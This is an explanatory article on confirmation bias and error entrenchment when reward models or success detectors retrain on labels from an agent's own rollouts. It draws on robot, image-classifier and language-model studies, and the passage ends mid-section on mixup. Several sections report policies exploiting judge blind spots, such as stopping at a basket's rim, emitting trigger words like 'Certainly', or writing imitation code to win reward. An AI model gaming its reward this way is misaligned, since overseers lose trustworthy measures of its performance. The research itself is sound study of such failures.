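# Confirmation bias in reward models and success detectors retrained on an agent's own rollouts

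## How a judge comes to learn from the behaviour it scores

In machine learning, confirmation bias occurs when a model trains on labels it generated itself. It fits the wrong labels along with the right ones and becomes more confident in both. Image classifiers are the familiar example. The problem is more complicated when one model acts, a second model scores the actions, and both then train on the scores, as in some robots and some language models.

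Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, built a simulated training loop for a robot arm whose task is to put a can of soup in a basket. The loop repeats in rounds. In each round, the model that controls the arm, called the policy, attempts the task from 300 new starting conditions. Each complete attempt is a rollout. A second model, the success detector, labels each rollout a success or a failure based on its final camera frames. The policy then trains further on only the rollouts labelled as successes, while the detector retrains on the labels it has just produced. Finally, the detector scores the old and new policies on further starting conditions. In one version of the loop, this comparison determines which policy continues to the next round.

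Nothing in this loop checks whether the can is in the basket. The researchers used that information from the simulator to count the detector's mistakes, but they did not train either model on it.

To see how a mistake gets in, suppose 200 of the 300 attempts succeed and 100 fail. In 95 of the failures, the can ends up on the table. The other five are look-alike failures, in which the gripper is still holding the can against the rim of the basket when the rollout ends. On camera, this looks much like a success. The detector accepts all 200 successes, two of the 95 plain failures and three of the five look-alikes. Its false-positive rate (the share of failures it accepts) is therefore 5%.

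The policy now trains on 205 rollouts, including three that reinforce stopping at the rim. The detector trains on data that labels three rim failures as successes and two as failures. If the retrained detector cannot tell the three from the two, the score that best fits all five is 0.6, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it will accept all five next time.

The same structure appears outside robotics under other names. A judge is any learned model that scores rollouts. For a language model, the rollout is usually a written answer. A success detector is a judge that outputs yes or no, and a reward model is one that outputs a score or a preference between two rollouts. A pseudo-label is a label that a model produces and training then treats as true.

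### Why developers retrain the judge

Human raters are the safest source of labels, but they are expensive. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, trained detectors on recordings that human raters had marked for whether the task succeeded and when. Where raters disagreed, a majority vote decided the label. The training set for one simulated household held 546,887 recorded trajectories. A conventional detector is often accurate only for the tasks and conditions in its training data, so a moved camera or a new instruction can mean another round of annotation. Du and colleagues reduced this problem by starting from a large pretrained model of images and text, which worked better in unfamiliar conditions than purpose-built detectors did.

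A developer could pay for labels once and then leave the judge frozen, rather than retraining it in every round. But the policy keeps changing, which is a problem for a frozen judge.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out why this matters for language models. In the standard recipe, people compare pairs of answers from an early version of the policy, and a reward model R learns from their choices. It does so through a formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

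P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Training adjusts R until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. A reward model generally cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, and the fit is most accurate on the kinds of answer the early policy writes often. As training moves the policy towards other answers, a different R would fit better. More comparisons of the old kind do not help, because even with unlimited data the reward model converges on the best fit for the old answers, which is generally not the best fit for the new ones. The visible symptom, which researchers call overoptimisation, is a score that keeps rising while the quality a human reader would see levels off or falls.

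A frozen judge does not have to fail in this way, or at least not quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a judge through 100 training steps of a small language model. The researchers had calibrated the judge beforehand, so that its stated probabilities matched how often answers were right. Across all 25,600 answers, its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, measured against the answer key, throughout training. This was a mild test, though, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, and such groups give the policy almost nothing to learn from, good or bad.

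The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that as a policy drifts, a reward model's scores can become miscalibrated or easier to exploit. It recommends evaluating the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

If the judge needs updating, the direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons, which Ackermann and colleagues describe as costly and slow. Their method instead reuses the original comparisons, retraining the reward model on them at intervals and giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy is more likely to write than the early policy was. Retraining a judge therefore doesn't require pseudo-labels. The weighting adds noise, because a few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate the fit, and the method can't supply a human opinion on an answer that nobody has compared. The other option is to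 collect new rollouts and find a cheaper way to label them.

### Where the labels come from

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that can stand in for human judgement. Formal proof checkers rank highest because they accept no false proof. They are followed by tests that run a program and inspect the result, then learned judges, and last a model's own confidence or its agreement with itself. Systems with higher-ranked signals have tended to improve more, although Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

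When a judge will be trained on a set of labels, the source of the labelling errors matters as well as how reliable the labels are. Errors caused by the judge, or by a policy trained on its scores, can recur in greater numbers in the next round, whereas errors unrelated to the judge do some damage but don't carry over.

Human labels belong to the safer kind. Raters misread videos and disagree with each other, but their mistakes do not normally follow from what the judge decided last week. (They could, if the raters saw its verdicts first.)

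An exact test is safer still. The simulator's record of the can's position does not depend on either model, and neither does an answer key in mathematics. Software tests are less reliable because they are incomplete, so a faulty program can pass all of them. A judge trained on the results would learn the same blind spot, and a policy might learn to exploit it. But retraining the judge does not change the tests, so the blind spot stays the same size.

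A weak check is an easily obtained but imperfect source of labels outside the judge. One common kind is a majority vote, in which a language model answers the same question many times and the most frequent answer counts as correct. Unlike the votes of the human raters above, these votes all come from one policy, so a mistake that the policy makes most of the time is labelled correct. Training on that label then makes the mistake more frequent, even though the judge never labelled anything.

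Other weak checks are simple rules. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one that needs no human. The policy first trains on the reward model's preferences. The reward model then trains on pairs of answers from before and after that update, with the newer answer labelled as better. Since policies do not improve on every question, the old reward model discards pairs in which it scores the newer answer much lower.

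The rule is reasonable if the update improved the answers. But if the policy has learned a habit that the reward model overrates, the rule still labels the newer answer as better, and the filter lets it through because the filter is that same reward model. A label source that looks external can therefore let the judge's error back in. Shi and colleagues added the filter to guard against noisy labels, but it catches only mistakes that the old reward model can detect.

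Finally, the labels can come from the judge itself, as in the soup-can loop. This is the most direct route, because the judge is retrained on its own earlier verdicts.

### Confirmation bias, entrenchment and narrowing

The definition of confirmation bias at the start follows *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019), which studied image classifiers. The paper describes the bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted. The network grows more confident in its mistakes and tends to become harder to correct later. This is also called noise accumulation, which is arguably a better name because it doesn't imply that the network has opinions.

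The term has a different meaning in psychology, where Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as unwitting selectivity in how people gather and use evidence. One of his examples is Peter Wason's task, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to find the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only triplets that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", all of these fit it too, so none shows that the guess is wrong. Language models can also show this kind of bias, and *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found that training models against it on a Wason-type task also helped them on a different task involving objects.

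In Wason's task the experimenter always answers truthfully, and the error survives because people ask the wrong questions. The soup-can loop differs because the feedback itself is false. Ordinary training on bad labels is enough to make a detector go wrong in this way, even if it has no bias toward its earlier verdicts.

Over several rounds, a labelling error can become entrenched, meaning that it persists or grows because later training data repeat it. Confirmation bias in a single round of training is one cause, and the policy's behaviour is another. After training on a few rim failures, the policy may produce more of them, so the next round's data contain more of the rollouts that the detector gets wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a related pattern, the "self-confirming loop", in which one model both produces the answers and evaluates them. The model then misses the same errors in both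 roles, and a reward tied to confidence is highest for the mistakes it makes with the most confidence. The robot's policy and detector are separate models, but training both on the same labels can also push them towards shared mistakes.

Narrowing is the loss of variety in the labelled data over rounds, especially the loss of recognised failures. It can begin even when every label is correct, because an improving policy fails less often and a detector retrained only on the latest rollouts gets fewer examples of failure each time. Mislabelling speeds this up, because each failure the detector accepts as a success is no longer available as an example of failure. If 290 of 300 attempts succeed and the detector accepts six of the ten failures, it has four examples of failure left to learn from. If it accepts all ten, or if no attempts failed, it has none.

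Narrowing is closer than confirmation bias to what Wason's subjects did. The judge can get worse even when every label is correct, because the data no longer include the cases that would show where its boundary is wrong. An exact test is therefore not a complete defence, since it can label every rollout correctly but cannot supply failures that the policy did not produce.

### Errors the policy finds and errors retraining creates

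If the detector's false-positive rate climbs from 5% to 31% over a few rounds, the rise alone does not prove that the detector's own labels have corrupted it. The invented numbers from the soup-can example illustrate why.

At the start, look-alikes made up 5% of failures. The detector accepted 60% of them and 2% of other failures, so it accepted 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 5%, of all failures. If the detector stays the same but the policy changes until half of its failures are look-alikes, that rate rises to 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.02, or 31%. The increase comes entirely from the policy producing more of the failures that the detector already tended to accept.

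The detector would also accept 31% of failures if the mix of failures stayed the same but retraining damaged the detector, so that it accepted every look-alike and 27% of the plain failures (0.05 × 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.27). The two cases can't be told apart by the overall acceptance rate, but they need different remedies. Freezing the detector would prevent only the second.

Researchers can distinguish errors the judge already had from errors created by retraining if they keep a copy of the judge from before the first round and score the same rollouts with both versions. Huang and colleagues did this and found both kinds. When the policy began holding the can at the edge of the basket, the retrained detector accepted 65 of 196 failures. The frozen copy also accepted the two examples they re-scored, so this error was present before retraining. In another run, retraining created the error: after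 a round of data with no failures, the retrained detector accepted later failures that the frozen copy rejected.

A rising error rate in a retrained judge is weak evidence of confirmation bias on its own. The experiments on classifiers, reward models, language models and robots provide stronger evidence when they include a frozen judge or some other comparison that holds the rollouts fixed.

Even that comparison can miss an effect of retraining. If both versions accept the same failure, the error did not originate in retraining, but retraining may have preserved it. A judge given correct labels for those rollouts might have stopped making the mistake after one round. To detect this, a researcher needs a third judge, retrained on the same rollouts with correct labels.

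## What theory predicts about training on one's own labels

A model that trains on its own labels can get worse, stay the same, or, under certain assumptions, provably improve. The outcome depends largely on whether the labels include the model's uncertainty or only its final prediction.

### One training step

Suppose a success detector computes a number z from a rollout and converts it into a probability of success, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training compares p with a target y, which is normally 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

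L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Training changes z in whichever direction lowers L. The slope of L with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dL/dz = p − y

If the target is the detector's own probability, then y = p, the slope is zero, and the detector learns nothing from the rollout. The soup-can loop instead rounds p to 1 or 0 and uses that verdict as the target. A detector that gives a rollout p = 0.60 then trains on y = 1. The slope is −0.40, so z and p both go up. With a step size of 1, p climbs from 0.60 to 0.69, then 0.75, then 0.80, whether or not the rollout really succeeded.

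In this simple case the verdict never changes, because the label always matches the verdict it came from. A blog post from Stanford AI Lab explains the same effect in deep networks, which can fit their own labels perfectly just by scaling up their outputs, without moving the boundary between the classes. The detector does become more confident, which makes later correction slower. One step on a correct failure label is enough to bring p from 0.60 to below 0.5, but it takes six steps from 0.99.

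New mistakes appear because a real detector computes z for every rollout from the same weights, so a training step on one rollout also changes z for similar rollouts. This is how the soup-can detector went from accepting three of five rim failures to accepting all five. If the next round produces five more rim failures, the detector will label them all "success", and the best-fitting score will rise from 0.6 to 1.0.

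### Sampled labels and confidence thresholds

Rounding turned 60% into 100%. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate this with photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether they are doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a classifier that always gives its most probable answer labels every new photograph "nurse", and the next training set is more skewed than the last. A classifier that draws its labels at random, choosing "nurse" two-thirds of the time, keeps the proportion the same. This matches the formula above, where the average slope is p − p = 0 if y is 1 with probability p.

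Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how far such a loop can drift. Suppose that in each round m new examples carry human labels and k carry the model's labels, and that a trained model's bias differs from the bias in its training data by at most δ. Then the total drift never exceeds

((m + k) / m) × δ

however many rounds the loop runs. With 100 human labels and 300 model labels per round and a δ of 2 percentage points, the limit is 8 points. With no human labels the formula divides by zero and there is no limit, and this is the situation of the soup-can loop. The theorem also assumes that new inputs always come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for photographs people upload, but not for an agent whose behaviour changes because of the labels.

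A detector that rounds can still behave somewhat like a sampler. Taori and Hashimoto build on earlier work showing that networks that fit their training set exactly tend to reproduce its label proportions when uncertain. Such a detector might accept about 60% of new rim failures instead of all of them, so rounding tends to push the acceptance rate to 100% but doesn't always.

Something similar may explain why language models can often train on their own text without drifting far. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated fine-tuning on a model's own output mostly left its traits unchanged or weakened them. The exception was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Each cycle pushed the model towards its predecessor and away from the initial model, and traits could grow. This growth disappeared when the researchers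 restarted every cycle from the initial model.

Developers who use rounded labels often add a confidence threshold, so that the detector trains only on rollouts where it is, for example, at least 95% sure. This threshold caps the push from any single label at 0.05, compared with almost 0.5 for a rollout near the 50% cut-off between success and failure. If the detector's probabilities are accurate, on average no more than 5% of the labels it keeps are wrong.

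That second benefit doesn't last by itself, because training on rounded labels inflates confidence. A rim failure that starts at 0.90 can pass 0.95 after training on similar rollouts, without any new evidence that it succeeded. A look-alike failure that the detector accepts with probability 0.97 passes from the start. The threshold also discards the ambiguous rollouts near the boundary, where a correct label would help most. Overall, the threshold slows the spread of uncertain mistakes but not confident ones, and it contributes a little to narrowing.

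### When self-training provably helps

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, gave conditions under which a network trained on pseudo-labels ends up more accurate than the model that wrote them. Their theorem relies on the idea of neighbours, meaning inputs that small alterations, such as a slight blur, can make overlap. It has four assumptions:

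- Take any group of examples within a class that is no larger than the share of a class the labelling model gets wrong. The group and its neighbours together must be more than three times as large as the group alone. This is the expansion assumption, and the multiple is the expansion factor c.
- Examples from different classes are almost never neighbours. The letter μ stands for the small share of examples that break this rule.
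- The labelling model mislabels less than a third of each class.
- Training penalises the new network for giving different labels to neighbouring examples.

The best network under this kind of training then satisfies

new error ≤ (2 / (c − 1)) × old error + (2c / (c − 1)) × μ

With c = 6, an old error of 10% and μ = 0.1%, the new error is at most 4.24%. (The c in the formula can't exceed one divided by the labelling model's error share in its worst class, so a poor labelling model weakens the guarantee even when the data are well connected.)

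The theorem relies on expansion, which guarantees that a patch of mislabelled examples has a larger set of correctly labelled neighbours. Training penalises the network for giving neighbouring examples different labels, so the penalty is lowest when the network gives the mislabelled patch the same label as those neighbours. Wei and colleagues contrast this with an older analysis of a related method, which needed every confident pseudo-label to be right.

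A success detector in a training loop can easily violate these assumptions. Failures include cans on the table, cans on the floor, arms that never moved and cans held against the rim, so they don't form one connected class. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that the analysis may not apply when a class consists of sparsely connected subclasses. If the detector mislabels most rim failures, few correctly labelled examples remain nearby to correct the mistake. On camera, the nearest neighbours of a rim failure are successes, so the consistency penalty would push its label towards "success".

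The one-third condition applies to each class separately, which matters when failures are rare. If failures make up 4% of rollouts, a detector that accepts half of them can be 98% accurate overall and still violate the condition.

Other proofs also need a decent starting point or a simple model. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes a result where the learned classifier comes within a chosen distance of the best possible one if the error rate of the first pseudo-labels is below a fixed constant. Zhang et al. (2022) proved in *How Unlabeled Data Improve Generalization in Self-Training?* that, for networks with one hidden layer, the benefit improves on the order of 1/√M, where M is the number of unlabelled examples. Researchers have also proved convergence for reward models that supply their own labels and guarantees for language models that grade their own answers.

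Wei and colleagues' theorem concerns a fixed set of inputs. Retraining a classifier does not change the unlabelled photographs it learns from, but training a policy on a detector's labels changes the rollouts the policy produces.

### Selection with a frozen judge

To see what changing rollouts do on their own, suppose the judge stays frozen. At first, 50% of the policy's rollouts are successes, 45% are plain failures and 5% are look-alike failures. The judge accepts 95% of the successes, 2% of the plain failures and 90% of the look-alikes. (These are invented numbers, with a judge more easily fooled than the one in the earlier soup-can example.) The accepted rollouts, as shares of all rollouts, are:

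- successes: 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475
- plain failures: 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009
- look-alikes: 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

The total is 0.529. Half of all rollouts are failures, and failures that the judge accepts make up 0.054 of all rollouts, so its false-positive rate is 0.054 / 0.50, or about 0.11.

Now let the next policy copy the accepted rollouts in exactly these proportions. Its success rate is 0.475 / 0.529, or about 90%. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

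| Round | Successes | Plain failures | Look-alikes | False-positive rate | Share of "failure" labels that are really successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 0.11 | 5% |
| 2 | 89.8% | 1.7% | 8.5% | 0.75 | 64% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 0.04% | 8.2% | 0.90 | 84% |

The policy is much better than when it started. The judge hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate has risen from 0.11 to 0.90 because the mix of failures has changed, as in the earlier soup-can example.

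Improvement also slows sharply. Each round multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for successes to its acceptance rate for failures. That ratio is 8.8 (0.95 / 0.108) in the first round, about 1.26 in the second, and about 1.06 in the third. With the judge still frozen, the policy needs about ten more rounds to get from a 92% success rate to 95%. If the judge accepted 98% of look-alikes instead of 90%, the look-alikes would slowly displace the successes.

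Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyzed the long-run effect of filtering with a frozen verifier. In their model, a generator produces data from its current estimate of some unknown quantities. The verifier discards points too far from what its own estimate predicts, and the generator refits itself to the rest. Early rounds can help because filtering removes noise, but the generator's estimate eventually converges to the verifier's, including any bias it has. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

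Yi and colleagues proved this for linear regression, then tested the procedure on an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds, the generator's digits were clearer with a filter but badly degraded without one. So a frozen judge can be very useful, even though its bias eventually limits what the policy can learn from it.

### What a retrained judge would learn from these rollouts

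Suppose the second round contained 300 rollouts and the judge retrains on its labels for them. It labelled about 279 rollouts successes, including 23 look-alikes. Of the 21 it labelled failures, about 13 or 14 were real successes, five were plain failures and two or three were look-alikes.

If the retrained judge can't distinguish between look-alikes, its best-fitting score for them is 0.90, so it accepts all of them. Retraining created this error, but it is small here because the frozen judge already accepted nine in ten.

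The failure labels are a bigger worry because most of them now belong to rollouts that succeeded. What the judge learns from them depends on why it rejected those rollouts. If the rejected successes had something in common, such as a gripper that blocked the camera's view of the can, the judge can learn that a blocked view means failure. If they had nothing in common, the best-fitting score for successes is 0.95, so the judge accepts them all and retraining removes the false rejections.

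It also stops the remaining progress, because a judge that accepts every success and every look-alike gives the policy no incentive to favour one over the other. The frozen judge accepted 95% of real successes and 90% of look-alikes, which left a slight incentive to favour real successes.

Obvious failures are so rare by the third round that 300 rollouts would probably include none. A judge retrained only on those rollouts would then get no new examples of a can on the table. It may or may not still recognize one from its earlier training.

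With correct labels, the second round would have been better than the first for teaching the judge to tell a can at the rim from a can in the basket, because it contained about 25 look-alikes, compared with 15 in the first. Training on the same rollouts could therefore correct the judge's mistake or entrench it, depending on who labels them.

### Errors the judge can see and errors it can't

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, modeled what happens over many rounds. In their setup, a cheap language model, the student, sends its answers to a stronger verifier. When the verifier rejects an answer, a teacher model supplies a replacement, and the student trains on it. In one version of the loop, the student also trains on its own accepted answers, including those the verifier wrongly accepted.

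The model splits the student's errors in two. Detectable errors, d, are wrong answers that the verifier rejects. Blind errors, b, are wrong answers that it accepts. From one round to the next,

d(t+1) = (1 − c) d(t)

b(t+1) = b(t) − g (d(t) − d(t+1)) + a b(t)

Here *c* is the share of detectable error that training corrects in each round (unrelated to the expansion factor above). The constant *g* measures spillover, since learning to avoid detectable mistakes can also prevent some blind ones. The last term represents false acceptances reused as labels, which add back a fraction *a* of the blind error in each round.

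Suppose the student starts with 45% detectable and 5% blind error, and take c = 0.5, g = 0.05 and a = 0.1. These values are invented to show the pattern:

| Round | Detectable error | Blind error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 4.4% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 7.4% | 7.5% |

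Total error falls until round 6 and then rises. Blind error grows from round 2 onward, but until round 6 detectable error falls faster than blind error grows. Someone who measured errors only with the verifier would see just the first column of errors, which improves in every round.

Recycling causes the upturn. If the student trains only on corrections, a is zero and the blind error settles at 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.45, or 2.75%, compared with 5% if the student is not trained. The equations let recycled error grow without limit, which an error rate cannot do, and Rajput and colleagues note that a realistic version would level off.

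When Rajput and colleagues simulated the loop, the upturn didn't happen. Their student was a simple classifier sorting inputs into ten classes, and their verifier accepted anything within a fixed region covering 70% of the inputs. Over eight rounds and 20 random seeds, the error of the student that recycled its accepted answers fell from 43.8% to 35.6%. The student that trained only on corrections reached 30.4%, so recycling did harm by comparison, but spillover more than made up for it. They estimated the spillover at about 0.83, far above the 0.05 in the example.

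Even so, at the end of the corrections-only runs, the verifier estimated that 4.6% of the answers delivered to users were wrong, when the true figure was 24.9%.

In the experiments with real language models, no student improved, because fine-tuning on the rejected questions damaged every student tested. The predicted pattern of improvement followed by a floor therefore remains untested outside the simulation. The gap in measurement did appear in one run on school mathematics problems, where the error rate measured by the verifier stayed at about 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Although this was a single run, the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

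The model's weakest assumption is that the blind region stays fixed. Rajput and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their measurements give reason to doubt it. The same verifier accepted 12% of wrong answers from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% from one with 14 billion, apparently because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. The verifier might likewise accept more of a student's wrong answers as the student improves during training. Rajput and colleagues also never retrained the verifier. Retraining it on good outside labels could have shrunk the blind region, while retraining it on its own verdicts could have expanded it.

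### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose the judge in the selection example made its false acceptances at random. It still accepts 10.8% of failures in the first round, but a look-alike is no more likely to be accepted than a can on the table. The policy's success rate rises from 50% to 90% in one round, as before. The false-positive rate then stays at 10.8%, and success reaches 98.7% in the third round and 99.9% in the fourth, compared with 91.7% and 92.2% in the original example.

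The policy can't exploit random errors, because every type of failure gets the same average reward. It can raise its average reward only by succeeding more often. If f is the false-positive rate and J is the acceptance rate for successes minus f, the average reward is f for a failure and f + J for a success. Training that compares rollouts cancels f, leaving a correct signal of reduced strength J.

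Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this for a common way of training language models, in which each answer's reward is measured relative to the rewards of other answers to the same question. When J is positive, wrong answers die out, and noise affects only the speed of learning. When J is zero, neither right nor wrong answers systematically gain, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. In their experiments on Python programming with artificial errors, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted.

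In the look-alike example, J falls from 0.84 to 0.20 and then to 0.05, even though the judge is frozen. Rad and colleagues allow for such drift by treating their equation as a description of the direction of learning at a given moment. A high J before training therefore doesn't guarantee a high J later.

The difference between random and consistent labelling errors matters even more when the judge is retrained. If 10.8% of failures have the wrong label at random, the best-fitting score for a failure is 0.108, well below the cut-off. The retrained judge then rejects every failure, which makes it more accurate than its own training labels. If the wrong labels are concentrated on look-alikes, the best-fitting score for those is 0.90, and the retrained judge still accepts them. Averaging over the labels therefore removes only random mistakes, and a judge's mistakes are usually consistent because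 they depend on what it sees in the rollout.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested consistent errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on arithmetic problems and deliberately added errors to a checker that had the right answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. False acceptances were more damaging. When the checker accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 and learning stalled, because almost every answer received the same reward.

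Egashira and colleagues also made the checker accept any output containing a trigger word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it and otherwise did mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended on what else came with the trigger, which the researchers measured as the average true advantage of outputs containing it. Triggers that were common at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers caused collapse, while those that accompanied right answers caused a plateau.

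One of their comparisons is a good argument against judging a checker by its error rate. They took the checker that accepted answers near the correct one and halved its range to accept answers on only one side. This checker made strictly fewer errors at the start, yet training with it went worse, probably because it consistently rewarded guesses that were off in the same direction.

When a perfect checker was used on one training step in ten, learning was only delayed where it would otherwise have plateaued, but collapse still occurred. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

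In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and similarly concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. They call a false acceptance exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In one study they cite, a language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase, and 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as "Thought Process:". In another, faulty software tests also made systematic errors, but the policy never learned to trigger them. The errors inflated the training reward, but false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps and accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

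Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They proved, for a simplified policy, that wrong rewards on outputs the policy rarely produces have little effect on training. The guarantee weakens quickly as training gets longer, so a rare look-alike is harmless only for a while. They also found that some errors help. If the policy produces a mediocre answer much more often than the best one, rewarding the mediocre answer accurately can keep the policy producing it for a long time, while a reward that is too low moves the policy away from it.

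Random errors can also do harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Slower learning can also become a permanent loss if the training budget is fixed. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so it isn't clear how well other models tolerate random errors.

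### What the models leave out

None of these analyses covers a judge and a policy that both retrain on the judge's verdicts. Wei and colleagues let the classifier change on fixed inputs, while Yi and colleagues, like Rajput and colleagues, let the generator or student change under a fixed verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe the largest gap in their field as theoretical, since random errors have been analyzed but there is no equivalent analysis of errors a policy can exploit. This gap exists even when the verifier is fixed. If the judge is also retrained, the analysis has to account for changes in both the judge and the policy.

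The models also assume that the policy can't produce new behaviour. In the selection example, it only changes the proportions of behaviour it already has, and in Rad and colleagues' equations, an answer that starts with zero probability never appears. Real policies generalise, so new look-alikes can appear in later rounds. For example, a robot arm that learns to stop at the rim may start dropping the can just outside the basket in round five, even if nobody saw this in round one.

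Sample size also matters. In the equations, a class with 0.04% of the rollouts is small but present, but a detector retrained on 300 rollouts will usually get no examples of it. Whether two runs of the same loop end up alike could depend on which rare failures are sampled and whether the judge memorises individual labels or averages over similar ones.

Finally, the constants are mostly unknown. Rajput and colleagues could estimate spillover in a simulation because they had the true labels, but its value could be very different for another task. Estimating it for a working loop would require the judge's error rates against the true labels in every round. Few studies record these rates, though Huang and colleagues did for their simulated robot.

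## Image classifiers trained on their own labels

Most of what researchers know about how models confirm their own mistakes comes from experiments on image classifiers since about 2017. These experiments are simpler than the soup-can loop because there is no policy and the images never change. If a classifier gets worse on a fixed set of test images, its training must be the cause.

### From self-training to confirmation bias

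Training a model on its own labels is a much older practice. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) traces it to papers by Scudder in 1965 and McLachlan in 1975. *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) describes the basic recipe, in which a model learns from a small labelled set, labels a large unlabelled set, and retrains as if its predictions were correct. The method was popular in language processing at the time, though it had little theory behind it. In 1998 Blum and Mitchell proposed co-training, in which two models learn from different features of the same examples and label examples for each other. Lee applied pseudo-labels to deep networks in 2013.

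In 2017 Tarvainen and Valpola separated the network that produces the labels from the network that learns from them. The labelling network's weights are a running average of the learning network's. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) cites their paper for the term "confirmation bias". Arazo and colleagues studied the bias in detail in 2019.

### The 2019 study

Arazo and colleagues used four datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training photographs, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. SVHN has 73,257 photographs of digits, and Mini-ImageNet has 50,000 photographs in 100 classes. The researchers kept between 250 and 10,000 true labels, depending on the dataset, and hid the rest.

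On CIFAR-10, the network first trained for ten passes on the labelled images. It then gave every unlabelled image a soft pseudo-label, meaning a set of probabilities such as 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% everything else. The network trained on these for one pass while recording its new probabilities, which replaced the old ones at the end of the pass. Training lasted 400 passes.

A soft label equal to the network's current prediction does not push that prediction in either direction. But soft labels alone gave the network too little guidance, so the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded confident predictions. This term can reinforce the network's current guesses, as rounding did in the soup-can loop. When the researchers made it five times stronger, the error with 500 labels rose from 13.68% to 25.92%, even with both of the remedies described below. Making it four times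 weaker also raised the error, to 23.50%.

The remedies were mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, and including at least 16 images with their true labels in every batch of 100. The table gives error rates on 5,000 held-out images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
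| With 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

For comparison, networks trained only on the labelled CIFAR-10 images had test errors of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. So naive pseudo-labelling helped when the network started with plenty of true labels, and apparently did harm when it started with few. (The comparison is rough, because the labelled-only networks had extra regularisation and a different set of test images.)

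The naive network fitted its pseudo-labels closely, and its confidence in its wrong predictions climbed steeply during training. Both remedies reduced that confidence.

### Why the remedies weaken the feedback

Mixup combines two training images and their labels in the same random proportion δ:

blended image = δ × image A + (1 − δ) × image B

blended label = δ × label A + (1 − δ) × label B

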